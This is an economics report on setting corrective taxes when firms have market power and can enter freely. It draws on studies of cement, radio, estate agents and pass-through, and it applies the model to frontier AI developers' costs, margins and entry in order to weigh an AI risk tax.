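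Free entry eliminates the welfare gain from the target. With the target at 0.62, each of the five firms earns a profit of about 54, so more firms enter. Output per firm falls back to 10 units, the number of firms rises to about 6.4, and welfare falls to about 1,275, below the 1,352 that the plain tax achieves. Ino and Matsumura note that their policy needs an entry licence tax when firms can enter. In the example, a fee of 54 would keep the number of firms at five and welfare at 1,422. A regulator that can't charge such a fee should leave out the target and tax every unit of emissions at 20.

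## Estimating entry, pass-through and demand curvature from real industries

In every example so far, the regulator knew the demand curve, the firms' costs and the harm. A real regulator has to estimate them, and the most important quantities are responses that may take years to appear.

| What to measure | What it decides | Data that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| How entry and exit respond to the tax | Whether to use the free-entry rule or the rule for a fixed number of firms | Openings and closures after a lasting cost change, compared with markets where costs did not change |
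| Fixed cost per unit | The size of the adjustment for market power | The cost of building and running a plant, or firms' decisions to enter at various levels of expected profit |
| Long-run pass-through | Whether the tax should be above or below the harm | Prices for several years after a cost change that affected every firm |
| Harm per unit and per firm | The starting figure d, and the case for a separate licence fee | Emissions or accidents at sites of different sizes, and at the same site as its output changes |

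Measuring harm requires sites whose output varies. If a site's emissions fall by a smaller percentage than its output, either some of the harm comes from operating the site regardless of how much it produces, or the last units produced are cleaner than average.

### What dearer entry did to US cement

Cement suits this kind of study because producers sell a nearly identical product and pollute heavily. Cement is also expensive to move by land, so firms compete within regions. The median US regional market has four firms.

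Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated how the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected this industry. The amendments required new plants to pass an additional environmental certification. They also provided for new emission limits, but none took effect in the years he studied, so the amendments should have changed entry costs but not production costs, and his estimates are consistent with that.

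Ryan combined prices and quantities from 27 regional markets with the output and capacity of individual plants in the 1980s and 1990s. He first estimated how likely firms were to enter, leave or expand, given the capacity already in a market. He then searched for the costs that would make those decisions profitable. If firms rarely build where a plant would earn $200 million over its life, for example, entry must usually cost more than that.

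The average sunk cost of entry, estimated this way, rose by 22 per cent, from about $183 million to $223 million. To measure the effect, Ryan simulated a market resembling Alabama's, with room for four firms. Starting with two established firms, the market has four firms in 78 of 200 simulated years at the new entry cost, compared with 132 at the old one. The average firm is also about 7 per cent larger, and the price is $1.44 a ton higher, or about 2 per cent. In present value, buyers lose about $63 million, the larger established firm gains $33 million, and total welfare falls by $30 million.

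Across all 27 markets, that comes to a loss of about $810 million. A market that starts with no plants loses about $120 million, which would imply a national loss of $3.2 billion. Ryan gives that figure little weight because it describes rebuilding the whole industry from nothing. Established firms gain from the regulation, but a static analysis, which holds the set of firms fixed, would have found that they lose.

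These estimates are imprecise; the standard error on the $810 million is $486 million. The estimated rise in entry costs is also at least four times the $5–10 million that industry sources expected certification to add. Ryan's data contain fifteen entries before 1990 and four afterwards, and his method attributes the whole decline in entry to the amendments.

Technology may explain some of it. In *Technology and Market Power* (2023), Miller, Osborne and colleagues find that concentration and markups in US cement rose between 1974 and 2019 while prices did not, and they attribute this to a new type of kiln. In Ryan's data, the average kiln's capacity grew from 239,000 tons in 1980 to 393,000 in 1998. Larger kilns would leave room for fewer plants even without the amendments.

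Ryan's welfare loss doesn't show that cement had too few firms, because he leaves out the benefits of cleaner air and because certification, unlike a licence fee, used up resources. The growth in firm size also doesn't show what a tax per ton would do, since higher entry costs make firms larger even when demand is linear.

### Where the best carbon price lies

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based emissions regulation and industry dynamics*, extended this model to carbon prices. Firms again decide whether to enter, leave or change their capacity, and then choose how much cement to sell. In coastal markets, they also compete with imports from producers that pay no carbon price.

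The three economists summarize their main results in *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, published by Microeconomic Insights. If a ton of carbon does $45 of harm, the best carbon tax is $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 in coastal ones. A matching charge on imports raises the best coastal tax to $25, above the inland rate, because coastal markets tend to be more competitive.

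Setting the tax equal to the harm can be worse than having no tax. When the harm is $30 a ton, a carbon tax of $30 lowers welfare by $18 billion. All four simulated policies lower welfare if the carbon price equals the harm and the harm is below $40 a ton. The policies that do best give firms free permits in proportion to their output or put a charge on imports. These permits encourage production, much like the emission targets in the previous section.

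The inland result is the most relevant to the earlier theory, because imports hardly affect it. The best tax there is $30 below the harm, whereas the rule for a fixed number of firms, t = d − m, would put it less than $10 below. With Ryan's estimated demand and four equal Cournot firms, each firm's margin on its last ton, m, is about 8 per cent of the price, which is less than $10 even at the higher price under the tax.

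An earlier draft, *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013), suggests the reason for the larger gap. In simulations that held capacity and the number of firms fixed, a carbon price of $21, equal to the assumed harm, had a negligible effect on welfare. When firms could also invest, shrink and leave, the same price caused a loss of more than $1 billion, firms cut their capacity, and the market became more concentrated. The draft's figures differ from the published ones, but the published summary also attributes part of the loss to exit and lower investment.

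The cement results probably understate the best tax. The model leaves out fuel switching and carbon capture because firms had not yet done enough of either for the data to show their costs. Fowlie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes regulation look more expensive than it would be. If firms could cut emissions without selling less, the best tax could be closer to the harm from those emissions. The model also leaves out local pollutants from the same kilns, such as sulphur dioxide.

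The harm is even less certain. Values in the 2013 draft range from about $5 to $65 a ton, a spread twice the size of the $30 inland adjustment.

### Measuring excess entry

Business stealing is likely to be expensive in radio, because a station's costs hardly depend on how many people listen. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) uses advertising prices, station numbers and listening figures from US cities to estimate demand and costs. It estimates that, compared with the best number of stations, free entry cost stations and advertisers 45 per cent of the industry's revenue.

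That calculation leaves out listeners, who pay nothing, so there is no price to show how much they value a programme. Including them could reverse the result. The Berry and Waldfogel (1996) working paper covers 135 metropolitan markets and puts the loss at 40 per cent. It reports that advertisers paid 4.5 cents for an extra hour of one person's listening. Free entry would bring in the right number of stations if that hour were worth roughly 14 cents to the listener, a little over three times what advertisers paid. Many people might pay that for an hour of a programme they like, though fewer would pay it for one more station in a familiar format.

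The study also infers station costs by assuming that free entry holds, so it can't test whether the last station really breaks even.

Later work allowed stations to differ in format and quality. *Optimal product variety in radio markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2016) finds that a planner who considers the welfare of market participants would still close 50–60 per cent of stations in most formats. *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* examines 243 US markets around the time of a 1996 law that relaxed ownership limits, and finds that greater concentration reduced entry but increased programming variety.

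Estate agents allow a better test of whether entry eliminates profit. Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, note that US agents typically charge 6 per cent of the sale price wherever they work. An agent earns $12,000 from selling a $200,000 house and $24,000 from a $400,000 one, although the second sale may take no more work. If entry is easy, the higher commission should attract agents until each sells so few houses that income returns to normal.

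That is what happened in cities with higher house prices. More people worked as agents, each sold fewer houses per hour worked, and their real wages were no higher. The commission rate did not fall, so sellers got no price benefit from the extra competition. In this respect the market resembles the earlier cartel, whose profits attracted sixteen firms to do work that one firm could have done.

This leaves out the quality of service, since agents with fewer sales might do more for each client. Hsieh and Moretti can't rule this out completely. They find that buyers in expensive cities spend only slightly longer searching, while houses sell somewhat faster. Sellers benefit from faster sales, so the extra agents may not have been entirely wasted.

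The radio and estate agent studies bear more directly on whether to limit entry or charge a licence fee than on the direction of a corrective tax, which excess entry in either industry would not determine. Both studies show that the case for limiting entry or charging a fee can depend heavily on benefits the data don't record.

### Measuring pass-through

A tax on an industry raises every firm's costs, so it may affect prices very differently from a cost increase at one firm. With five firms and linear demand, a cost increase at one firm raises the price by only a sixth of that increase, because its rivals expand output. If all five firms face the same increase, the price rises by five sixths of it before any firm leaves.

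Muehlegger and Sweeney (2021), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, found that pass-through in US oil refining ranged from near zero to complete, depending on whether a cost was specific to one firm, shared by its region or shared by the whole industry. They separated these types of cost using the fall in some refiners' input costs during the fracking boom. RBB Economics, in a review for the UK Office of Fair Trading, likewise warns that firm-specific and industry-wide pass-through rates can differ significantly.

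Using 30 years of data, Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017) found in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* that cement prices rise by more than the full increase in fuel costs. A 2014 draft of the paper had found complete pass-through across the industry. The difference is small, but under the long-run test, complete pass-through implies a tax equal to the harm, while higher pass-through implies a tax below the harm.

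Other industries pass on less. *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker, 2020) found that, in the short to medium run, firms in the industries studied passed on 70 per cent of changes in input costs caused by energy prices.

Even a long data series may yield only a short-run estimate. Fuel prices rise and fall, and few firms would build or close a plant because of a change they expect to reverse. If prices respond to fuel costs within a year or two, an estimate from 30 years of data still describes a nearly fixed set of firms, so it can't be used directly in the free-entry test.

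The next table shows the error from ignoring this. It uses the earlier formulas for five identical Cournot firms, with marginal damage of 20, a margin of 10 and harm proportional to output.

| Early pass-through | Implied ε | Long-run pass-through | Tax if the regulator treats the early figure as long-run | Correct tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.14 | 0.90 | 41.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 25.6 | 17.8 |
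| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 15.5 | 12.7 |

The regulator sets the tax too high in every row, and in the second row it sets the tax above the harm when it should be below. An early pass-through estimate of one or more correctly implies a tax below the harm, because long-run pass-through is then above one. Both cement estimates therefore imply a tax below the harm if they describe a fixed set of firms, which agrees with the simulations.

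A figure below one is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the number of firms. In an industry of five firms, early pass-through of 0.7 would indicate concave demand and a tax above the harm. With two firms, a straight demand curve produces pass-through of 0.67, so 0.7 would suggest a tax very close to the harm. The 70 per cent estimate from manufacturing covers several industries and an intermediate period, so a regulator shouldn't apply it to any single industry.

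Estimates of who bears a tax can also help show whether entry and exit have finished. Miller, Osborne and Sheu calculate that cement producers would bear about 11 per cent of the burden of carbon regulation. Ganapati and colleagues find that consumers bear 25–75 per cent less than standard models with complete pass-through and perfect competition imply, so producers bear more. If identical firms break even before and after a tax, producers bear none of it in the long run. A substantial producer share therefore suggests that the estimate covers a period before entry and exit have finished, or that some firms have lasting advantages over their rivals.

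### What it costs to ignore market power

Some researchers estimate the best tax directly from demand and margins. O’Connell and Smith (2024), in *Optimal sin taxation and market power*, estimated it for a UK tax on sugar-sweetened drinks. They found that firms' margins lower the best rate, and that a government that ignores market power achieves a welfare gain 40 per cent smaller than it could. The loss is similar in the unit-elastic example, where a tax equal to the harm lost about half of the possible gain.

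Part of their adjustment depends on who receives the profits. Profits go mainly to richer people, so a government that cares about equality gives less weight to profits lost through the tax and can set a somewhat higher rate. This would matter much less in an industry where entry eliminates profit. Before borrowing an adjustment from the drinks market, a regulator should therefore find out whether margins pay for fixed costs or reach the owners as profit.

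### Errors that change the answer

A researcher can determine the curvature of demand before looking at any data. Ryan assumes that the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price. If that elasticity is η, ignoring its minus sign, then

ε = 1 + 1/η.

This is always above 1, so under free entry the curvature rule sets the tax below the harm by more than half the margin, whatever the data. If the researcher instead fits a straight demand curve to the same prices and quantities, the rule sets the tax equal to the harm.

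The size of the adjustment then depends on the estimated elasticity. Ryan's preferred estimate is 2.96, which makes ε about 1.3. His estimates across six specifications range from 0.15 to 3.21, and the lowest would make ε nearly 8. He rejects low elasticities partly because they would imply that a modern plant costs several billion dollars, far more than newspaper reports and company accounts suggest.

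Independent evidence supports the assumption for cement. With four firms and an elasticity of 2.96, the Cournot model predicts early pass-through of about 1.09, and Miller, Osborne and Sheu say that their finding validates the pass-through assumed in earlier research. A regulator without such evidence should calculate the tax under several demand curves and check whether it is always above the harm or always below it.

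Accounting profit causes a different error because it leaves out the cost of building the plant. Ryan estimates that the average cement firm has a margin of 39 per cent and earns about $16.5 million a year before that cost. At his estimate of $230 per ton of yearly capacity, a plant of average size would cost about $180 million to build. At the discount rate in his model, it would have to earn about $20 million a year to repay that, and more to repay the separate cost of entry. He also sets the yearly fixed cost of operating a plant to zero, because every plant in his data produced every year and the savings from stopping could not be estimated.

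Firms might absorb a large tax and keep their existing plants open, because much of the plants' cost is sunk, but few would build replacements. A regulator that mistook the 39 per cent for economic profit might overlook this and expect firms to stay.

Losses can also mislead, because free entry implies that a firm expects to break even over its life, which may include years of losses. Suppose a firm loses 100 a year for three years while it builds up its business, and its investors require a return of 10 per cent. To break even, it must earn about 33 a year from the fourth year onwards. If firms in its position expect to earn 60, more will enter, and if they expect 20, some will leave. The accounts for the first three years look the same in each case.

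The cement industry took a long time to adjust after demand and prices changed. The average US price, adjusted for inflation, fell from $112 a ton in 1980 to $64 in 1993. Ryan's data include 51 exits before 1990 and six afterwards. A regulator that assumed zero profit in the middle of that decline would have wrongly concluded that the industry had reached its long-run size when it was still losing firms.

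## Describing the frontier AI market in the model's terms

Ryan could study nearly two decades of records on cement plants. For frontier AI, the most detailed public source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed it in October before selling shares to the public. The company would be the first stand-alone frontier developer to list, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders can't yet check its costs and losses in a similar filing. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Most of the financial figures below therefore describe only Anthropic, and those of other developers may differ considerably.

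Even output is hard to measure. Developers often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, but a token from a better model is worth more. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to many developers' models. They found that the average price per token hardly changed during 2025, while the models customers used became, on average, steadily more capable. Researchers can count tokens in parts of the market, but Q adjusted for quality is unknown.

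### Fixed costs

Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find large economies of scale in AI, with training as the main fixed cost F and running the model as the unit cost c. F and c are hard to separate because the same chips and data centres, known as compute, are used for both. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates part of it.

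| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Company |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Company |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Company |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Estimate |

The last row is the closest to F. It grew about fivefold in a year while revenue grew fourteenfold, so it fell from slightly more than revenue to about 36 per cent of revenue.

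Compute is only part of the fixed cost, because researchers' salaries don't depend on sales either. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for serving, marketing and the fees of companies that resell Claude. It still made an operating loss of $693 million, so its remaining costs, mostly research and administration, must have been about $11.4 billion, or 70 per cent of revenue. F for the half-year was therefore between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion, depending on how much of the payroll and other overheads would stay the same if Anthropic sold less.

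These sums are far larger than the usual estimates of a model's training cost. Korinek and Vipra's 2024 working paper *Concentrating Intelligence* cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. A developer also has to train new models continually to stay competitive, so F is closer to a yearly cost than to the one-time cost of building a plant. Developers choose much of this spending, as in the earlier cases where firms chose their fixed costs.

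Data-centre commitments need separate treatment because they don't belong wholly to F or to c. The expense is fixed if Anthropic uses a new data centre to train models, but it rises with output if the same building is used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion on compute, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About half of that falls before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion falls in the twelve months from October 2026, which is roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

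### Margins and profits

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic had 12 cents of each dollar of sales left after serving costs in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. Deducting marketing and resale fees as well reduces the 85 cents to the 66 cents used above. The model's margin lies between 66 and 85 cents, because resale fees rise with sales while some marketing costs do not.

Scarcity may explain part of this margin. Anthropic says that customers want more than its compute can supply. Chip time spent serving customers is then unavailable for research, and that research may be worth more than the recorded cost of serving them. If so, the true c would be higher than the reported figures suggest, and the true margin lower.

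Despite the wide margin, Anthropic roughly broke even on operations. It earned $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third, and its operating loss over nine months was about $1.3 billion, just under 4 per cent of revenue. This is consistent with free entry, under which fixed costs use up the entire margin. But a company with plenty of cash would report the same result if it spent all its earnings on research in the hope of larger profits later, even if rivals could not enter.

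The much larger net loss is weak evidence about either possibility. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, of which $94 billion is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who can take shares instead of repayment. That right becomes more valuable as the company's value rises, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. Operating losses account for about 1 per cent of the net loss.

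Growth makes any single quarter a poor guide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. Compute costs rose faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that they were $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. This implies compute costs of about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

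Some of the industry's profit may go to its suppliers. Korinek and Vipra's working paper cites an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A share that large usually lets a seller charge well above cost, but it doesn't show how much profit Nvidia makes from any one developer. Anthropic now also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, which gives it some bargaining power.

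The supplier's margin matters for measuring F. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on chips that cost $4 billion to make. Its fixed cost is $10 billion, but society has used only $4 billion of resources, and the other $6 billion is the chip maker's profit. In the earlier examples, a firm that left the industry saved society its whole fixed cost. How far that is true of AI developers is unknown.

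### Who has entered, and how

The frontier has three or four firms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. Korinek and Vipra found that the same four had the highest-ranked models in November 2024 on a leaderboard based on users' choices between two models' answers. Users preferred the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58 per cent of the time.

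A larger group behind them releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib put these models about six months behind the frontier, but their source is an article from 2024, and the lag may have changed since. They argue that the followers will keep up because a model that matches the best of a few months ago costs a fraction as much to train. Each further gain in capability takes a disproportionate increase in compute, and training methods become more efficient every year. The group includes China's DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral. Xiaomi has joined more recently, and Meta has followed its freely available Llama models with a new line called Muse.

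The OpenRouter data show three kinds of entry. The number of companies that run other people's open-weight models for customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. The number of creators of open-weight models reached 75, but the number of creators that keep their models closed stayed at ten from April to December 2025. Entry looks close to free for firms that host models, fairly easy for those that follow the frontier, and rare for those that sell their own closed models. These counts come from a single marketplace, where start-ups make up a larger share of customers than in the wider economy, and some of the ten closed creators are not near the frontier.

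xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can contest the market. A newcomer has to obtain chips that established developers have already reserved and offer those developers' researchers a premium to move, which raises the cost of entry but doesn't prevent it.

The funds come largely from investors or from a parent company's other business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Investors have therefore funded future expansion much more than past losses. Other companies are raising money on a similar scale. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta is seeking up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and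 servers.

Investors' valuations give a rough test of whether entry is free. Reuters reports that some unnamed current and prospective investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than ten times the $141 billion it has raised. If a newcomer could reach the same position for $141 billion, many would try, and the prospect of more competitors would lower the valuation. The gap therefore suggests that investors expect something to keep newcomers out. However, it may also include a reward for risk, because early backers couldn't know which developers would succeed. If they put equal amounts into ten firms and only one survived, they would need a tenfold return on that firm to break even. The valuation also changes quickly, having been about $2 trillion shortly before.

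So far, firms that gave up have often recovered part of what they spent. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license the technology of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and hired most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals. An investor who expects such a deal if the firm does badly will accept a riskier entry, but nobody has measured how much of a frontier developer's spending the deal would recover.

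### How often the lead changes, and whose customers move

On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of usage at some point in 2025. The most popular model usually kept its position for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Even so, concentration was fairly stable. The largest developer typically had between a quarter and half of all tokens, and the second largest had between 15 and 30 per cent.

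This turnover suggests that entrants take customers from incumbents, but the data on individual launches are less clear. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell almost as much as the new model's rose, and usage of other developers' models hardly fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new demand. Demirer and colleagues looked at about 20 days around each launch, in a market where total usage was growing fast, so they could easily have missed slower losses by incumbents. xAI did gain substantial share from Google and Anthropic in the months after it released a cheap coding model in August.

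Business stealing between developers is therefore only partly measured. It also differs from business stealing in the running example, because a developer that replaces its own model every few months draws most of the new model's customers from its previous one.

The products differ. Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of usage by December 2025. Different developers led in programming, translation and legal work. Some customers may just not bother to switch. In separate data from Microsoft's cloud service, about half of firms used a single model in any month, and most of the rest did more than 90 per cent of their work on one.

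### Do developers compete on quantity or on price?

In the Cournot model firms choose quantities, whereas AI developers publish prices. The main alternative model is Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut each other until the price equals unit cost. Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that the market was close to Bertrand competition, because observers said that developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving users.

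David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that set prices can still end up at the Cournot outcome if they have to build capacity first. Suppose three firms in the running example spend 20 to build each unit of capacity and can then run it at no cost. Each builds 20 units, and the price is 40. No firm gains by charging less, because it already sells everything it can make. A firm that charged 41 would sell 19 units and take in 779 instead of 800. If each firm had built 50 units instead, any two could meet all demand even at a price of zero, so undercutting would drive the price to zero. The result also depends on Kreps and Scheinkman's assumption that the cheapest units, when they run out, go to the buyers who value them most. Other assumptions can make competition fiercer.

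Parts of this description fit frontier AI well. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it and says it has consistently had more demand than compute. A developer in that position gains little from cutting its price because it couldn't serve the extra customers.

But Anthropic's capacity is less rigid than the theory requires. In the third quarter of 2026, it added $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It also uses no more than 27 per cent of its compute to serve paying customers, so in a price war it could move some compute from research to serving them. More efficient models can also serve more users on the same chips. And Anthropic reports the shortage only for itself, so other developers may not face one. If new data centres open before customers are ready to use them, the industry could come to resemble the second case in the example, with too much capacity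 and falling prices. Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink for this reason.

Lower costs reduce prices under both Bertrand and Cournot competition, so falling prices alone don't show which model fits the AI market better. The price of the cheapest model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level in two years, but better chips and methods were also cutting costs during that time.

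Price changes to existing models are more informative. On OpenRouter, closed models usually kept their launch price while they were on sale, and new versions often launched at the same price as old ones. Weighted by usage, prices of closed models changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. Many companies, sometimes more than 20, host the same open-weight model and undercut one another.

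Prices of closed models have moved more since then, at least for the cheaper ones. *There's not enough AI*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, cites OpenAI's 80 per cent cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. The new price was a twenty-fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheap models like Luna compete most directly with open-weight models.

At the frontier, limited capacity and differences between products seem to limit price cuts, so Cournot is a better approximation than price competition for now. For hosts of open-weight models, price competition is the more natural starting point.

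Ownership complicates both models, in which firms ignore their rivals' profits. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it compute, resell Claude and offer competing models. When Google takes a customer from Anthropic, Google loses some of what it would have earned as a shareholder and supplier, so it may compete less hard than an independent firm would.

### Demand elasticity and pass-through

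For the most careful estimate of price sensitivity, Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that offered the same open-weight model on the same day. They found that a host charging 1 per cent more sold about 1.11 per cent fewer tokens. Part of this response is automatic, because the marketplace's software chooses the host for some customers and takes price into account.

The elasticity of 1.11 is for a single host, whose customers can switch to another host selling the identical model. If every host raised its price together, usage would fall by less. Demirer and colleagues infer that market demand is substantially less elastic in the short run, but they do not estimate it. Even for a single host, 1.11 is surprisingly low. A firm that took it as its long-run elasticity would charge about ten times its unit cost, which few hosts could sustain against 20 others with the same model. The estimate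 therefore probably describes customers' habits over days or weeks.

Anthropic's margin offers an indirect check on η, the elasticity of market demand. With four equal Cournot firms, the margin as a share of price is 1/(4η), so a margin of 66 to 85 per cent would imply that η is between about 0.3 and 0.4. This fits the view that market demand is inelastic, but it isn't a measurement, because it assumes Cournot competition and identical products, and it attributes the whole margin to market power when some of it may come from scarce compute.

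Demand curvature, ε, is unknown, and no estimate of short-run or long-run pass-through for AI services appears to have been published. The closest evidence is a statement by Anthropic, reported by Tom's Hardware, that two of its 2026 models reduced customers' costs by about 40 and 25 per cent through lower prices and greater efficiency "while preserving our margins". This shows a company passing on some of its savings, but it doesn't give a pass-through rate, because the models themselves improved and only one firm's costs are involved. The statement also leaves unclear whether Anthropic preserved its margin in dollars, which would mean pass-through of exactly one, or as a percentage of the price, which would mean pass-through of more than one.

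A better estimate might come from the open-weight hosts. They rent similar chips, so a lasting change in rental prices would affect all of them at once, and the model they sell stays the same. But the estimate would be for hosting and might not apply to the frontier.

### Could the market tip to one firm?

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered at a loss and one or a few survived to earn monopoly profits. They expect the rising cost of frontier models to reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But they add that the market is growing too, and that it is unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

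In the running example, if the fixed cost doubles while the number of buyers stays the same, the market has room for between four and five firms instead of seven. If the number of buyers also doubles, there is room for seven again. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than its fixed costs, which is evidence against tipping. However, a firm's revenue can grow because it is taking over the market, not only because the market is expanding. *Full Transcript*, published by excessreturnspod, includes the analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Anthropic's revenue in those twelve months was $19.7 billion, or about 18 per cent of that. The share is rough because Azhar also counts spending on products built on developers' models.

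Korinek and Vipra also thought that data from users could help a leading developer improve its models, though they didn't consider it the main source of improvement. This advantage now looks even smaller, as Goldstein and Salib argue, because developers increasingly train models on problems with answers that a computer can check.

A seemingly stronger force is that a developer with better models can use them to build the next generation faster, which could let a small lead grow. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Google, where AI produced more than a quarter of new code when they wrote. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Such figures come from the companies themselves and don't measure how much faster research proceeds. Rivals also have capable models, so the advantage depends on how far one developer's internal tools are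 ahead of the others', which outsiders can't observe.

Margins have changed the most since 2024. Korinek and Vipra described developers whose prices barely covered the cost of serving users, and it is easy to imagine a shake-out in such an industry. At least one leading developer now covers that cost several times over. Higher margins make it easier for a firm in second or third place to pay for its next model, but they also give the leader more to spend on staying ahead.

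## Deciding whether an AI risk tax should be above or below estimated harm

We searched for published work that applies the free-entry result to AI developers and found none. The conclusions below come from applying the general model to AI, so they depend on how well the model fits the AI industry, whose demand curve nobody has measured.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) is the closest match, since it combines a Pigouvian tax, competing firms and free entry. But its firms are employers that replace workers with AI, and the harm is the spending lost when workers are laid off. A firm that automates a task keeps all the savings in wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales, so the right tax equals the part of the loss that falls on its rivals. In the paper's illustrative figures, each 100 of wages cut costs the industry 35 in sales. A monopolist would bear all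 of that loss and need no tax, while the tax would be about 26 with four firms and 31.5 with ten. The tax on AI risk wouldn't rise with the number of firms in this way, because the harm falls mostly on people outside the industry.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models Cournot competition, but among firms that all buy from one AI provider, and it studies minimum safety rules instead of a tax. Other proposals set the tax equal to the harm. For example, *Cognitive Debt* (2026) adds up three external costs of relying on AI, including systemic risk, and proposes taxing AI use at their total.

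### Features that raise or lower the tax

The table assumes the regulator has a single tax on use. "Above" and "below" mean the tax is above or below the estimated harm from one more unit of use.

| Feature | Direction | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of entry to the tax | Below if few firms leave; otherwise demand curvature matters | If nobody leaves, the tax saves no fixed costs and cuts output that is already too low | Moderate: entry at the frontier is rare, but the long-run response is unknown |
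| Demand curvature | Above if concave, below if convex | Surviving firms grow in the first case and shrink in the second | None for AI |
| Safety work as a fixed cost per model | Above | Larger developers spread the cost over more use | Moderate for safety training, weak for other safety work |
| Harm per developer | Above, unless a separate charge covers it | Each exit also avoids harm from training and testing | Such harm exists, but its size is unknown |
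| Foreign or untaxed rivals | Below | Their models replace some of the use that the tax discourages | Strong on direction, weak on size |
| Product variety | Below | Each exit removes a product that some buyers prefer | Weak: developers lead in different tasks, but the top models are close substitutes |
| Benefits to outsiders | Below | They offset part of the harm | Plausible, but hard to measure |

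Safety work matters because much of it costs the same however many customers a model has. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to tokens and that the accident rate per token falls as a power, β, of the amount of safety training data. Because a developer pays for the data only once, a 1 per cent rise in its output makes more data worth buying, and its total harm rises by only 1/(1 + β) per cent, or 0.8 per cent if β = 0.25.

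Suppose five firms face linear demand and sell 10 units each, and each spends 20 of its 100 in fixed costs on safety data. The best tax is then 20 per unit of harm when marginal damage is only about 14. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, however, and the cost of some safety work grows with use. Screening every request for signs of misuse costs roughly twice as much when there are twice as many requests, so it gives no reason for a higher tax. The argument also fails if the tax ignores how safe a model is, because a flat charge per token, however high, gives a developer no reason to buy safety data.

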